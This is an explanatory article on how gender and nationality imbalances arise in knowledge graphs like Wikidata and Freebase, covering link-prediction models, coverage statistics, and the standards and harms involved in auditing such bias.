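# Gender, nationality, occupation and salary in knowledge graphs: how biased associations arise and how they are audited

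## Knowledge graphs about people and the models trained on them

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things, for example between a person and an occupation. Every large graph has gaps, and researchers train models to fill them. Given a person and the relation "occupation", a model scores how plausible each candidate occupation is, and the score can depend on the person's gender. In *Understanding Gender Bias in Knowledge Base Embeddings*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2022) estimated how the scores of a model trained on part of a graph called Freebase would change if the graph recorded the other gender for a person and everything else stayed the same. They used a formula because retraining the model for every person would have taken too much computation. Recording "male" mostly made the true occupation of engineers and lawyers easier to predict, while recording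 "female" did so for fashion models and actors. These are changes in score, and the model's top-ranked occupation may well stay the same.

### Facts as triples

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple, written (head entity, relation, tail entity). Wikidata, the open graph that holds structured data for Wikipedia and its sister projects, gives each entity a number starting with Q and each relation, which it calls a property, a number starting with P. Marie Curie, for example, is Q7186. Wiki Education's *Presenting facts, not context*, a lesson for new editors, shows how a sentence from her Wikipedia biography becomes several triples, including (Marie Curie, occupation, physicist).

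Three properties matter most for audits of gender, nationality and work. For Curie they look like this, with the values that literarybibliography.eu's *Marie Curie* lists under the same headings:

| Head entity | Relation | Tail entity |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie (Q7186) | sex or gender (P21) | female (Q6581072) |
| Marie Curie (Q7186) | country of citizenship (P27) | France |
| Marie Curie (Q7186) | country of citizenship (P27) | Poland |
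| Marie Curie (Q7186) | country of citizenship (P27) | Russian Empire |
| Marie Curie (Q7186) | occupation (P106) | physicist (Q169470) |
| Marie Curie (Q7186) | occupation (P106) | chemist |
| Marie Curie (Q7186) | occupation (P106) | university teacher |

A person can have several correct tails for the same relation. Wikidata's page for *occupation (P106)* refers editors to two neighbouring properties, "field of work" (P101) and "position held" (P39), so an audit that reads only P106 misses whatever editors have recorded under the other two. Editors can also attach sources and dates to a triple, such as the year a citizenship began, but many models are trained on the triples alone.

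### Source graphs and research extracts

Most research on this subject draws on four graphs. Volunteers and their automated scripts write Wikidata. A full copy that Das and Soni (2025) filtered for *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata* still had 1.32 billion triples, linking 93 million entities through 8,763 relations. DBpedia takes its facts from infoboxes, the summary panels beside Wikipedia articles, as Kraft and Usbeck (2022) explain in their survey, *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*. Freebase was a collaborative graph that Google bought in 2010 and later closed, though researchers still use old copies. The fourth version of YAGO combines facts from Wikidata with a stricter scheme of classes.

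The graphs also differ in how they express the same fact. Freebase has a relation from a person to a profession and an inverse relation from the profession to the person. Wikidata has far fewer relations, and not all of them have an inverse. Du and colleagues warn that such differences might have a large impact on results, so a finding on Freebase may not hold on Wikidata.

Researchers usually train models on extracts from a knowledge graph rather than the whole graph. Two common extracts are FB15k-237, with roughly 15,000 entities and 237 relations from Freebase, and Wikidata5m, with about five million entities from Wikidata, each paired with a descriptive text from Wikipedia. *Towards Automatic Bias Detection in Knowledge Graphs* (Keidar, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) audited models trained on both.

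An extract can leave out data that an audit needs. Wikidata12k, a smaller extract, contains no information on gender or occupation, and Radstok, Chekol and Schäfer (2021), in *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased, or is it the data*, had to look both up in the full graph. A model trained on Wikidata12k can therefore learn about gender only indirectly, from other facts. The rule for selecting people can also exclude some of them. Das and Soni built separate graphs for 21 countries and regions by collecting the people whose P27 (country of citizenship) triple names the place, which leaves out anyone with no recorded citizenship.

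To build the extracts for *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, Sasaki (2025) kept only people as nodes and linked them by family ties and similar relationships. Everything else about a person became a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each attribute the person has. Sasaki also removed the labels and directions from the links, because most of the tested methods work best on plain links. As a result, the model can't distinguish a parent from a sibling, and the data is no longer a graph of triples. The Wikidata version still has 1.1 million people and 4.9 million links.

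### Link prediction

Link prediction means ranking the candidates for the missing part of a triple. A typical query is (Barack Obama, occupation, ?), the example used in *Model-Agnostic Bias Measurement in Link Prediction* (Schwertmann, Kannan Ravi and de Melo, 2023). The model scores every entity in the graph as a possible tail and ranks them by score, and the top-ranked entity is its answer.

The graphs need this because too much is missing to fill in by hand. Radstok and colleagues cite figures showing that more than 75% of the people in Freebase have no nationality on record. In *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, Kronk (2026) analysed a Wikidata download of 6.5 million people, only 38% of whom have a citizenship statement.

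Schwertmann and colleagues trained several models on three million facts about people and tested them on facts held back from training. TransE, a simple and popular model, ranked the right tail first 32% of the time and among the top ten 49% of the time. For DistMult, another standard model, the figures were 22% and 44%. These predictions are useful as suggestions given how many candidates there are, but an editor who accepted every first-place answer would add many errors to the graph.

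### Score functions

TransE and DistMult are embedding models. They learn a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each entity and relation, and use a score function to turn the three embeddings of a triple into a single number.

TransE treats a relation as a step through space. Starting from the head and adding the relation should land close to the tail, and the score is the distance by which the step misses. In the version that Du and colleagues use, with h, r and t for the embeddings of head, relation and tail:

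score(h, r, t) = ‖h + r − t‖²

A low score means a plausible triple. Real embeddings often have a few hundred numbers each, but two are enough to see how it works. Suppose Marie Curie sits at (1, 2) and the relation "occupation" is the step (2, −1). Their sum is (3, 1). Now take three candidate tails, with positions invented for the example:

| Candidate | Position | Miss from (3, 1) | TransE score |
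|---|---|---|---|
| physicist | (3, 1.5) | (0, −0.5) | 0.25 |
| chemist | (4, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| opera singer | (1, 3) | (2, −2) | 8 |

The model ranks physicist first, although before the step the point nearest to Curie is opera singer, at a squared distance of 1, compared with 4.25 for physicist. *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings* (Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that the plain distance between a person and an occupation is a poor guide to what the model will predict, because the model never uses that distance.

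The example also shows how a change elsewhere in a person's data could affect the result of the occupation query. All of Curie's triples, including the one about gender, affect her position during training. If a different set of triples had placed her at (1.5, 1.5), the sum would be (3.5, 0.5), physicist would score 1.25 and chemist 0.5, and the top answer would change. A smaller move would change the scores without changing their order.

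DistMult multiplies where TransE adds. It takes the first number of each of the three embeddings, multiplies them together, does the same for the second number and so on, and sums the products:

score(h, r, t) = h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + …

Here a high score means a plausible triple. With Curie back at (1, 2), the same invented vectors give physicist 3, chemist 6 and opera singer −4, so chemist now comes first. The order can change because embeddings are only meaningful under the score function used to train them. DistMult's known weakness is that swapping head and tail leaves the product unchanged, so "A is the parent of B" and "B is the parent of A" get the same score. ComplEx keeps the multiplication but uses complex numbers and flips the sign of the tail's imaginary part, which lets the two directions score differently.

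Papers can use the same model name for different scoring formulas. Fisher and colleagues also call their model TransE, but they compare h + r with the tail by a dot product, so higher scores are better. Raw scores from two papers are therefore not comparable.

### Training against false triples

A graph holds only facts that someone entered as true. A model trained only on these facts could make every TransE score zero by giving all entities the same vector and setting every relation vector to zero. Training therefore needs false triples, usually made by replacing the head or tail of a true triple with a random entity. For example, (Marie Curie, occupation, physicist) becomes (Marie Curie, occupation, opera singer).

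The embeddings start out random. At each step the training program compares a true triple with a false one and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what it should do:

loss = max(0, margin + score of the true triple − score of the false triple)

The margin is a fixed number that sets how much better the true triple must score than the false one. With a margin of 1 and the scores above, the sum for opera singer is 1 + 0.25 − 8, which is negative, so the loss is zero and the embeddings don't change. For chemist, the sum is 1 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.25. This loss is positive, so the program adjusts the embeddings slightly to bring physicist closer and push chemist away.

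But Curie was a chemist, and the program rejects a swap only if the resulting triple is already in the graph. If nobody had entered that occupation, training would treat a true fact as false. The model thus learns from gaps in the graph, and the choice of false triples can affect the associations it learns. Du and colleagues use one false triple for each true one, while Fisher and colleagues use 1,000 and train the model to give the true triple the highest probability in the batch.

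### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network builds each entity's representation from those of its neighbours, layer by layer. Every node starts with a list of features, such as the ones and zeros in Sasaki's extracts. In the first layer, the network averages each node's list with those of its neighbours, multiplies the result by a grid of learned weights, and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The second layer does the same with the new lists, so a person's representation also carries information about the neighbours of neighbours. Some networks learn how much weight to give each neighbour instead of taking a plain average. A final step turns each person's list into a prediction. In Sasaki's Wikidata task, that prediction is "politician" or "not politician", and training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the known cases. This task is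 classification and involves no ranking of tails, but a graph neural network can also do link prediction. CompGCN, which Das and Soni compare with TransE and DistMult, mixes the embedding of each relation into the information a node receives from its neighbours, so it keeps the link labels that Sasaki's extracts omit.

### Uses, and what an audit has to choose

Companies including Google, Amazon, LinkedIn and Bloomberg use knowledge graphs in search, recommendation and spoken question answering, according to Schwertmann and colleagues. A graph's contents can reach the public quickly. In July 2018, the search assistants of Google and Apple wrongly told users that the comic-book writer Stan Lee had died. Radstok and colleagues say the likely source was a script that had entered his death in Wikidata a few days earlier. This false fact could have reached users without a trained model, but embeddings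 feed into the same kinds of product.

Another use is checking new facts. A system can score a proposed triple before anyone adds it to the graph, and reject it if it looks implausible. Fisher and colleagues raise concerns about this use. Small changes in score matter most here because, with a cut-off, they can decide whether a true statement about someone's occupation is added, even when they are too small to change the order of a ranking.

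Anyone who audits such a model has to choose a sensitive attribute and a target attribute. The sensitive attribute is the personal characteristic whose influence the audit examines, typically one protected by law or common decency, such as gender, nationality, religion or age. The target attribute, which Schwertmann and colleagues call the target property, is what the model predicts about the person, usually occupation but in some studies a salary band. In the opening case, gender is the sensitive attribute and occupation is the target attribute.

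Both have to be in the data in a usable form, which can be difficult. Wikidata records sex and gender in a single property, P21, and most audits keep only the values "male" and "female" because the others are too rare to analyse. Das and Soni calculated age from dates of birth, classed people aged 19 to 45 as young and people aged 60 to 90 as old, and left out everyone in between. For nationality, researchers mostly use citizenship as a substitute and then sort the countries into groups; Sasaki uses Western and non-Western. Marie Curie has three citizenships, so her group depends on how the researcher classifies Poland and the Russian Empire.

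## Who is recorded in Wikidata and similar graphs

Wikidata has entries for more than 10 million people. Among those with a recorded gender, there are nearly three men for every woman. About half of the recorded citizenships are of countries in Western Europe and North America. Unequal headcounts are the best-known form of group imbalance, but a model can also learn from differences in how much editors entered about each person, which facts they left out, and which categories they had to choose from. These imbalances don't always occur together. Women are heavily outnumbered in Wikidata, but their entries seem to be about as full as men's.

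### How many people of each group

In June 2024, women made up 20.9% of all the people in Wikidata and men 60.3%, according to Martel and Villeneuve in *Using Wikidata to Quantify the Gender Gap in Biographical Resources*. Most of the others had no recorded gender, and excluding these people raises the share of women to about 26%.

Mixing percentages of all people with percentages of people whose gender is recorded can make a change in record-keeping look like a change in who is covered. In a blog post, ultimategerardm (2016) concluded that the gap between men and women grew substantially between April 2014 and April 2016. Over that period, however, the share of people with no recorded gender dropped from 31% to 7%. Among people with a known gender, the share of women fell by less than one percentage point.

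| Date | People counted | Women | Men | No gender recorded | Women as a share of women and men | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | 1.3 million | 12% | 57% | 31% | 16.9% | ultimategerardm |
| April 2016 | 3.1 million | 15% | 78% | 7% | 16.0% | ultimategerardm |
| June 2024 | over 10 million | 20.9% | 60.3% | 19% | 25.7% | Martel and Villeneuve |
| August 2026 | 6.5 million (an extract) | 23% | 57% | 20% | 28.7% | Kronk |

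The rise since 2016 is large, but the last step is less certain. Kronk's download holds fewer people than the 9 million Radstok and colleagues had already counted in March 2021, so it must be an incomplete copy of Wikidata, and the missing people may differ from those it includes.

Researchers have tracked these shares for a decade. The Wikidata Human Gender Indicators, a dataset from 2016, broke them down by period, place, culture, occupation and language. Centelles and Ferran-Ferrer (2024), in *Assessing knowledge organization systems from a gender perspective*, report that checks against three outside datasets supported the dataset's accuracy.

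The share of women varies greatly by occupation. In Kronk's data, women are 11% of physicists, 15% of computer scientists and 0.6% of baseball players, but 81% of nurses, 98% of beauty pageant contestants and almost exactly half of opera singers. These associations are already in the triples before anyone trains a model on them.

Extracts used in research can have a stronger gender imbalance than the graphs they come from. Wikidata12k has 4,905 men and 717 women (13% female), and DBpedia15k, an extract from DBpedia, is 14% female. An audit of either extract starts from a stronger imbalance than an audit of all of Wikidata would.

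Kronk found that countries in Western Europe and North America have about 53% of the citizenship statements and 14% of the world's population. The United States has the most, with 9.5%, followed by Germany, Japan and France. Norway, with fewer than six million people, has 3.4%. Combined with the gender imbalance, this means that women from outside Western Europe and North America appear at about a ninth of the rate their share of the world's population would suggest.

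Figures on race are harder to interpret. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on gaps in Wikidata, cites an analysis by Shaik and colleagues (2021) in which white people were 37% of everyone recorded but 84% of scientists and 71% of engineers. Kronk found that only 1.2% of entries list an ethnic group. The 37% must therefore come either from a small labelled group or from inferring people's race, and its accuracy depends on which method was used.

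### How many facts each person has

Two people in the same graph can be described very unequally. In *SQuIREL*, Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão (2026) compared the entries of 14,467 writers from Nigeria and the United Kingdom. They scored each entry on six measures: how specific its facts are, how many details (such as dates) editors have attached to those facts, how well sourced the facts are, how many other entries link to the person, how many outside databases the entry links to, and how many languages it covers. A clustering program then sorted the entries into three groups by their scores.

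| Writers | Number | Stubs | Middle | Rich entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian women | 426 | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| Nigerian men | 1,396 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| UK women | 4,649 | about a third | 53% | 15% |
| UK men | 7,996 | about a third | 44% | 24% |

Scores differ far more by citizenship than by gender. UK writers score higher than Nigerian writers on all six measures, while the gender differences are small and change direction between the two countries. Nwachukwu and colleagues suggest that campaigns to improve coverage of women may explain why Nigerian women score slightly higher than Nigerian men, but did not test this.

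UK women writers have slightly higher specificity scores than UK men, which may be partly an effect of the formula. The score is higher for rarer values. Each fact gets log₂(N/n) points, where N is how often the property occurs among the writers and n is how many of them have that particular value, and the result is multiplied by how common the property is. Before that multiplication, a value that half of the writers share gets 1 point, and a value that one in 1,024 has gets 10. Women are a minority of the writers, so "female" is a rarer value than "male" and adds more points.

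A model that learns from the triples alone misses the differences in sourcing, attached details and languages.

Ripoll and colleagues cite an analysis in which Western artists typically had four times as many statements as non-Western artists. Centelles and Ferran-Ferrer report that Hollink and colleagues (2018) found equal numbers of facts on male and female Members of the European Parliament. In Wikidata12k, an extract of Wikidata, however, men have 5.41 facts each on average and women have 3.49.

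### Which facts are missing

Radstok and colleagues examined all 9,028,271 people in a March 2021 copy of Wikidata. It listed a gender for 78% of them, an occupation for 70% and a given name for 62%, but a language for fewer than 17% and a religion for fewer than 3%. Freebase has similar gaps, with no place of birth for over 70% of its people.

The more facts a study needs about each person, the more people it has to leave out. *Quantifying the Gap* (Zhang and Terveen, 2021) could use only people with a recorded gender, occupation, date of birth and citizenship. Just under 46% of the 5.5 million people in Wikidata in October 2019 had all four.

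Completeness can also get worse. Automated scripts raised the share of people with a recorded gender from about 69% in April 2014 to nearly 94% by June 2015, but it fell to 78% by March 2021. The number of people had almost tripled in the previous five years, and imports probably created entries faster than anyone filled them in.

Kronk tested seven properties, including gender, citizenship and occupation, and for all of them rejected the assumption that values are missing purely by chance, which would shrink the data without distorting it. For most properties, whether a value was missing seemed to depend on other information in the data, which an analyst can partly correct for. For ethnic group and sexual orientation, it seemed to depend on the missing value itself, although no test on the recorded data can prove this.

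Only 15,240 people in Kronk's data have a recorded sexual orientation, and about three quarters of them are not heterosexual, compared with about 12% in the international surveys Kronk used for comparison. Editors mostly leave heterosexuality unstated, so a model trained on the recorded values would wrongly represent most people as not heterosexual. Kraft and Usbeck call the general problem reporting bias, meaning that people tend to write down what seems unusual to them.

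### Which categories exist

In *Non-Binary Gender Representation in Wikidata*, Metilli and Paolini traced the history of Wikidata's property P21 through the editors' archived discussions. Editors created the property on 4 February 2013, two days after someone proposed it. Its English name was "gender", but the Italian, Portuguese and Czech names meant "sex". In December they dealt with the confusion by merging the two concepts and renaming the property "sex or gender" in all languages. An auditor therefore can't tell from a P21 value whether it refers to the sex assigned at birth or to the person's identity. Centelles and Ferran-Ferrer describe continuing calls for separate properties.

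By December 2021, Wikidata used 31 values for sex or gender, but almost everyone is recorded as male or female. In April 2022, Metilli and Paolini counted about 5.7 million men and 1.8 million women, including 282 trans men and 1,089 trans women, as well as 585 non-binary people and 132 intersex people. About 8 per 100,000 were non-binary, compared with an estimated 360 per 100,000 in the population. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, since nobody can reliably assign a non-binary identity to most historical figures.

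How editors arrange Wikidata's gender values also affects who is counted as a woman. Between 2014 and 2016 the hierarchy did not class transgender women as women, so a query for all women left them out. Transgender women still have a separate value, so the many audits that keep only "male" and "female" exclude them.

Many gender (P21) values are guesses. In Wikidata's first two years, at least seven automated editing programs (bots) added gender to millions of entries. Some took it from Wikipedia categories or library databases. Others inferred it from first names, marking everyone called Alice as a woman, or from the most common pronoun in the person's Wikipedia article. The same name can be male in one language and female in another, and Metilli and Paolini think that many errors remain despite later corrections. These errors may be more frequent for some countries than for others, which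 is a particular problem for audits by gender and nationality.

A model could still infer gender from family relations if P21 ("sex or gender") were deleted from the training data. Editors replaced "brother" and "sister" with "sibling" in 2017 but kept separate properties for mothers and fathers. Anyone the graph lists as a mother is therefore identifiable as a woman without a P21 triple.

Occupation categories also vary in how specific they are. Zhang and Terveen tried to match Wikidata's occupations to those in US labour statistics and found that 42 Wikidata occupations, such as "baseball player" and "sports commentator", fell within a single official category for athletes, coaches and umpires. Only seven of the 133 most common occupations in their data had a one-to-one match. Narrow categories can also lead to undercounts, because a chemist whose entry says only "theoretical chemist" is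 missing from a count of chemists unless the researcher includes subcategories.

### Where the imbalance comes from

Much of the gender gap is older than Wikidata, because for centuries women had little access to the positions that earned people a biography. The gap is smaller for people born more recently. TexLibris, a University of Texas library blog, reports figures from the tracking tool Humaniki showing that women are the subjects of 23% of Wikipedia biographies of people born in 1963 and 29% of those of people born in 1983. Ripoll and colleagues cite a forecast of parity for people born in 2034.

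Notability rules preserve the older imbalance. Wikidata requires serious, public sources that can be used to describe a person, and Wikipedia's rules are stricter. Martel and Villeneuve argue that these rules, meant to keep out individual editors' biases, exclude women who have had too little published about them. The physicist Donna Strickland had no Wikipedia article until she won the Nobel Prize.

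This may no longer hold for academics. ThePrint's *Wikipedia's gender gap is reversing* (2026) reports that women who teach biology at 146 leading US research universities are now more likely than their male colleagues to have a Wikipedia biography. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, covered similar findings for professors in Germany. It also reported that women's biographies get as many views and edits as those of comparable men and tend to be longer. However, professors are a small, well-documented group, and if most of them are men, men could still have more biographies even when each woman is more likely to have one.

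Zhang and Terveen examined whether Wikidata's editors add to the gender gap that already exists in the professions. For US citizens born since 1950 who were chemists, computer scientists, economists, psychologists or sociologists, they compared the share of women in Wikidata with the share in the US workforce and among winners of each profession's awards, without judging which comparison was fairer. Wikidata was no more male than reality, and its entries on women and men were of similar quality. But the best-covered professions were male-dominated ones, such as American football. A graph can match reality within every profession and still be very unequal overall. If it held 900 male footballers and 100 sociologists, 50 of them women, only 5% of its people would be women.

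The findings on five academic professions in one country may not carry over to actors or politicians. A broader test by Abián and colleagues (2022), which both Ripoll and colleagues and Centelles and Ferran-Ferrer summarise, compared editing on Wikidata with page views on Wikipedia. It found no gender gap beyond what readers' interests would explain, but a larger gap between richer and poorer countries than those interests would explain. Page views are an imperfect measure of need, since nobody can view an article that doesn't exist. Still, the result suggests that Wikidata's editors are more responsible for the imbalance in citizenship than for the one in gender.

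In a 2021 survey of Wikidata's community, 75% of respondents were men and 16% were women. Radstok and colleagues use "interest bias" for the effect of what editors care about, and "availability bias" for the effect of what they can easily import.

Bulk imports are the clearest case of availability bias. "Researcher" was by far the most common occupation in the March 2021 data, at 20%, and Radstok and colleagues trace this to imports of scientific papers. In *DIVINWD*, Saletti, Consonni and colleagues report that more than 45 million of Wikidata's 117 million entries in December 2025 were scientific publications. When they selected papers whose authors all had their own entries, 1.4 million papers and 867,392 authors remained.

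Imported data carries over the gender balance of its source. Women make up 3% of the people whom Wikidata links to the official directory of the US Congress, and 51% of the 329 entries imported from a directory of Japanese Canadian artists.

In *WikiBias*, Stranisci, Lai and colleagues ran a program over the English Wikipedia biographies of 105,951 writers to extract links between people that Wikidata lacked. This added many triples and improved the coverage of writers of non-Western origin, but it lowered women's share of the data. The new facts about women were also more often about marriage and parenthood. Kraft and Usbeck describe one extraction program that mislabelled women's names more often than men's, and another that found spouses more reliably for men, even though more of the women in its data had spouses.

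### Comparison with other reference works

If Wikimedia's editors or rules were the main cause of the gender gap, the gap should be smaller in other reference works. Martel and Villeneuve tested this with 80 encyclopedias, biographical dictionaries and databases. Many Wikidata entries list the person's identifier in such works, so a query can find everyone with, say, a Britannica identifier and count them by gender.

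| Source | Women |
|---|---|
| Biographical Directory of the US Congress | 3% |
| Dictionary of Canadian Biography | 6% |
| Encyclopédie Larousse | 9% |
| Encyclopædia Britannica | 11% |
| All 80 works together | about 14% |
| English Wikipedia | 19.8% |
| Deutsche Biographie | 20.8% |
| Wikidata | 20.9% |
| Dictionary of New Zealand Biography | 27% |

In more than half of the works compared, women make up 10% or less of the people recorded. Women make up 20.9% of everyone in Wikidata, including the roughly one fifth with no recorded gender. Wikidata's lead would be larger if those people were left out.

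*Cartographier le fossé des genres dans les ressources biographiques* (Martel and Villeneuve, 2026) was an update presented at Wikimania 2026, the Wikimedia movement's annual conference. The share of women across the same 78 works was 11.4% in 2025 and 11.8% in 2026. With 23 more works, it was 11.2%. These figures are lower than the earlier 14%, apparently because they exclude two very large databases, without which the original share was also about 11%.

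Most established works have a wider gender gap than Wikimedia projects do. That fits an explanation in terms of the historical record and the published sources that all of them draw on. But the comparison doesn't rule out a contribution from Wikimedia's editors, because it ignores when people lived. Many of the works concentrate on earlier centuries, while Wikidata includes many living athletes and researchers, so a fair test would compare people born in the same decades. The method also covers only people whom someone has already linked to Wikidata, and it assumes that gender didn't affect who got linked.

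The share of biographies about women grows slowly, even where editors work to raise it. Volunteers in Wikipedia's WikiProject Women in Red have been writing women's biographies since 2015. Between June 2024 and March 2026, the share on English Wikipedia rose from 19.8% to 20.3%.

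## When an association counts as a bias

Nearly all the nuns in Wikidata are women, and so are most of the nurses. Gender and occupation are associated in both cases, but few people would want a model to treat nuns as equally likely to be men, while many would object to one that steered women towards nursing. Counting triples can show that an association exists, but calling it a bias also requires a judgement that it is unfair. Kraft and Usbeck call a model biased if it represents social groups in systematically and unfairly different ways. Fisher and colleagues also include unfairness in their definition, and add that ideas of fairness change, so a model can learn associations that people once accepted and now reject.

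### Five test cases

A link between gender and occupation can be a statistical regularity that correctly describes the people in the graph, or it can follow from the definition of the occupation. A model can turn a regularity into a stereotype by applying the group's pattern to an individual. It can also serve one group worse, for example by finding men's missing occupations more often than women's. Several of these cases can apply to the same occupation.

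Fisher and colleagues counted the men and women with each occupation in their copy of Wikidata:

| Occupation | Men | Women | Source of the association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nun | 8 | 1,754 | Definition |
| Baritone | 44 | 0 | Mostly definition |
| Military commander | 1,077 | 0 | History |
| Banker | 6,664 | 280 | History and present inequality |
| Nurse | 212 | 1,896 | History and present inequality |

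Nun is the easy case, because a model that predicts "female" for a nun makes no unfair assumption. The eight men are probably data errors. Fisher and colleagues call baritone "potentially" male by definition. The word names a vocal range that is conventionally male in classical singing, but a transgender woman can have a baritone voice.

The earlier counts also show zero women among military commanders, but the definition of the occupation doesn't exclude women. In Kronk's 2026 data, women are 0.16% of military commanders. A model trained on the earlier counts alone could not have distinguished this zero from the one for baritones.

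Headcounts overstate the association between bankers and men and understate the one between nurses and women, because Wikidata has roughly three men for every woman. There are 24 male bankers for each female one, so a man in the graph is about eight times as likely as a woman to be a banker. There are nine female nurses for each male one, so a woman in the graph is more than 20 times as likely as a man to be a nurse. Opera singers are also associated with women in Wikidata, although only half of them are women, because women are only 29% of the people with a recorded gender.

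An association can be accurate and still lead to unfair decisions. Suppose a fact-checking system rejects the statement that a particular woman is a banker, partly because she is a woman. If she is a banker, the system has used a pattern that is true of the group to reach a false conclusion about her. It could make the same mistake about a male nurse.

Auditors can detect a difference in service only by comparing the model's errors between groups. If a model found the missing occupation of 60 out of 100 male bankers but only 40 out of 100 female bankers, it would serve women worse even if every triple in its training data were true. Fairness metrics can conflict, so a model that passes a test of equal service may fail a test of equal predictions.

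### Female presidents and female popes

In *Debiasing Knowledge Graphs* (2018), Janowicz, Yan and colleagues used a small experiment to show why identical patterns can call for different treatment. They extracted all the popes, US five-star generals and US presidents from DBpedia and added each person's gender, which DBpedia lacked. Then they ran AMIE+, a program that searches a graph for if-then rules and scores how reliably each rule holds. Three of the rules it found were that popes are male, five-star generals are male and presidents are male.

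All three rules had very high confidence scores because the data contained no counterexamples. They all describe the data correctly, but for different reasons. Only a man can become pope, so Janowicz and colleagues treat the rule about popes as true by definition, and a model can apply it to future popes. Nothing about the rank of five-star general excludes women, but the rank is no longer in use, so the rule will never generate a new triple. The presidency, however, will have new holders, and a model that predicts they will all be male turns a fact about the past into a restriction that, as Kraft and Usbeck point out, doesn't exist in US law.

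"By definition" is slightly too strong for the papacy, since the Catholic Church makes the rule and could change it. A graph that reflects the rule is still accurate, even if someone thinks the rule unjust. The useful test is whether the other group is kept out by a rule in force, by a closed list, or only by what has happened so far. Catholic priests, among whom Kronk found no women, belong with the popes, and military commanders belong with the presidents. The counts don't contain this information, so somebody has to supply it from another source.

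### Whether to correct the graph

Janowicz and colleagues are wary of debiasing, although their argument seems to invite it. Debiasing depends on social norms, which may differ between countries, and they ask whether the methods could also be used for censorship and manipulation. The worry is reasonable, because a technique that makes a model more likely to predict female politicians could make it less likely to do so if the target were reversed.

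The reply is that leaving the graph unchanged also favours a norm. Kraft and Usbeck argue that a factual graph describes the world as it is, so a model trained on it to fill in missing facts carries existing inequalities into its predictions. In an interview about the survey, Kraft said that even an accurate graph can establish these inequalities as "a desirable truth".

The facts in a knowledge graph also depend on choices that are not neutral. Iliadis and Gonzalez (2026), in *Wikidata's Worldview*, examined Wikidata's terms and classifications and concluded that they carry deep cultural assumptions. Kraft and Usbeck give examples of such choices, including how many spouses a person may have and whether to class someone as a terrorist or a protester. Sorting people by country also requires settling disputed questions. Kraft and Usbeck describe an experiment by Demartini (2019), who asked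 online contributors whether Catalonia is part of Spain and got widely diverging answers.

This reply shows that both options involve a norm, but they may not be equally risky. The danger of censorship is greatest when someone changes the record itself. Deleting true triples about male presidents or adding false ones about female presidents would make the graph less accurate, whereas changing how a model fills gaps leaves the record intact. Consistent with this distinction, Kraft and Usbeck conclude that knowledge graphs may be suitable as sources of historical facts, but not for inferring various personal attributes.

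### Four standards of comparison

Researchers judge whether a graph is skewed by comparing it with a standard. That standard may be equal shares for every group, each group's share of the general population, the present workforce in the occupation, or the notable people of the period, such as winners of professional awards.

For gender, an equal share and a share based on population are both about 50%, but for nationality they differ widely. Norway has 3.4% of Wikidata's citizenship statements. It would have 0.5% if each of the world's roughly 200 countries had an equal share, and less than 0.1% if shares matched population. Norway is therefore overrepresented about sevenfold by the first standard and about fiftyfold by the second.

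Whether the share of women among computer scientists in a knowledge graph counts as biased can depend on the comparison data. Kronk found that 14.8% of the computer scientists in Wikidata are women. Kronk divides a group's share in the graph by its share in the comparison data and calls the disparity severe if the result is below 0.5 or above 2. The workforce figure below is for 2025 and comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*.

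| Standard | Women expected | Wikidata's share divided by this | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 0.30 | Severe |
| General population | about 50% | 0.30 | Severe |
| US workforce in computing and mathematics | 27.5% | 0.54 | Below the workforce, but not severe |
| Award winners | similar to Wikidata's share | about 1 | No clear disparity |

The result of the workforce comparison depends on which job category a researcher picks. Using software developers, 20.3% of whom are women, would raise the ratio to 0.73, while using computer systems analysts, 44% of whom are women, would lower it to 0.34 and make the disparity severe again. The closest match is "computer and information research scientists", but the Bureau gives no percentage of women for this small group. Kronk's data also covers all countries and periods, while the workforce data covers one country in one year.

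The last row is based on Zhang and Terveen's comparison of five academic professions in the United States. Both Wikidata and the award lists were much more male than the workforce, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The finding that Wikidata is "no more biased than the real world" therefore holds only if award winners represent the real world. With just five professions, the test could also have missed a modest difference.

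A deeper problem with workforce comparisons is that most jobs don't make anyone notable. *Monitoring the Gender Gap with Wikidata Human Gender Indicators* (Klein, Gupta and colleagues, 2016) ranked occupations by their gender ratios in Wikidata and in US labour statistics. The rankings correlated moderately, at 0.47, where 1 would mean an identical order. Sportsperson and politician, the largest occupations in Wikidata, had no match in the labour statistics, while jobs such as lodgings manager had no match in Wikidata. Comparing ranks also can't detect a gap that affects every occupation, because the order would be the same if Wikidata had half the expected share of women in each one.

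Auditors who use award lists avoid the notability problem but assume that the awards were fair. Klein and colleagues also compared countries and found that the share of women in Wikidata was more closely related to an index that includes positions of power than to one that includes life expectancy. They inferred that notability depends more on power than on health. If so, comparing Wikidata with notable people tests whether editors add to the existing inequality of recognition, but does not measure that inequality itself.

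Ripoll and colleagues suggest that differences that reflect the real world, such as a lack of female Members of the European Parliament from some countries, "may not truly be 'gaps'" in Wikidata, or at least that editors may be unable to fix them there. But they also warn that a badly chosen comparison can entrench a gap. The comparison should depend on the purpose of the audit. Award lists are a sensible standard for checking whether editors overlook notable women, but the share of women among computer science prizewinners should not limit how often a careers tool recommends the field to women.

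### Two kinds of harm

Allocative harm is an unfair distribution of opportunities or resources, such as jobs or loans. Representational harm covers insults, distorted portrayals and the omission of a group. Janowicz and colleagues mention image searches for "CEO" that show mostly men, which is a representational harm. They also warn of systems that advise men to become doctors and women to become nurses. If people follow this advice, or an employer uses it, the harm becomes allocative.

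Representational harm can lead to lost opportunities. Fisher and colleagues worry that a fact-checking system would accept the statement that someone is a politician less readily if the person is a woman. If the system rejected the statement, she would be missing from the graph, which is representational harm. If organisers then used the graph to find speakers, she could also lose an invitation.

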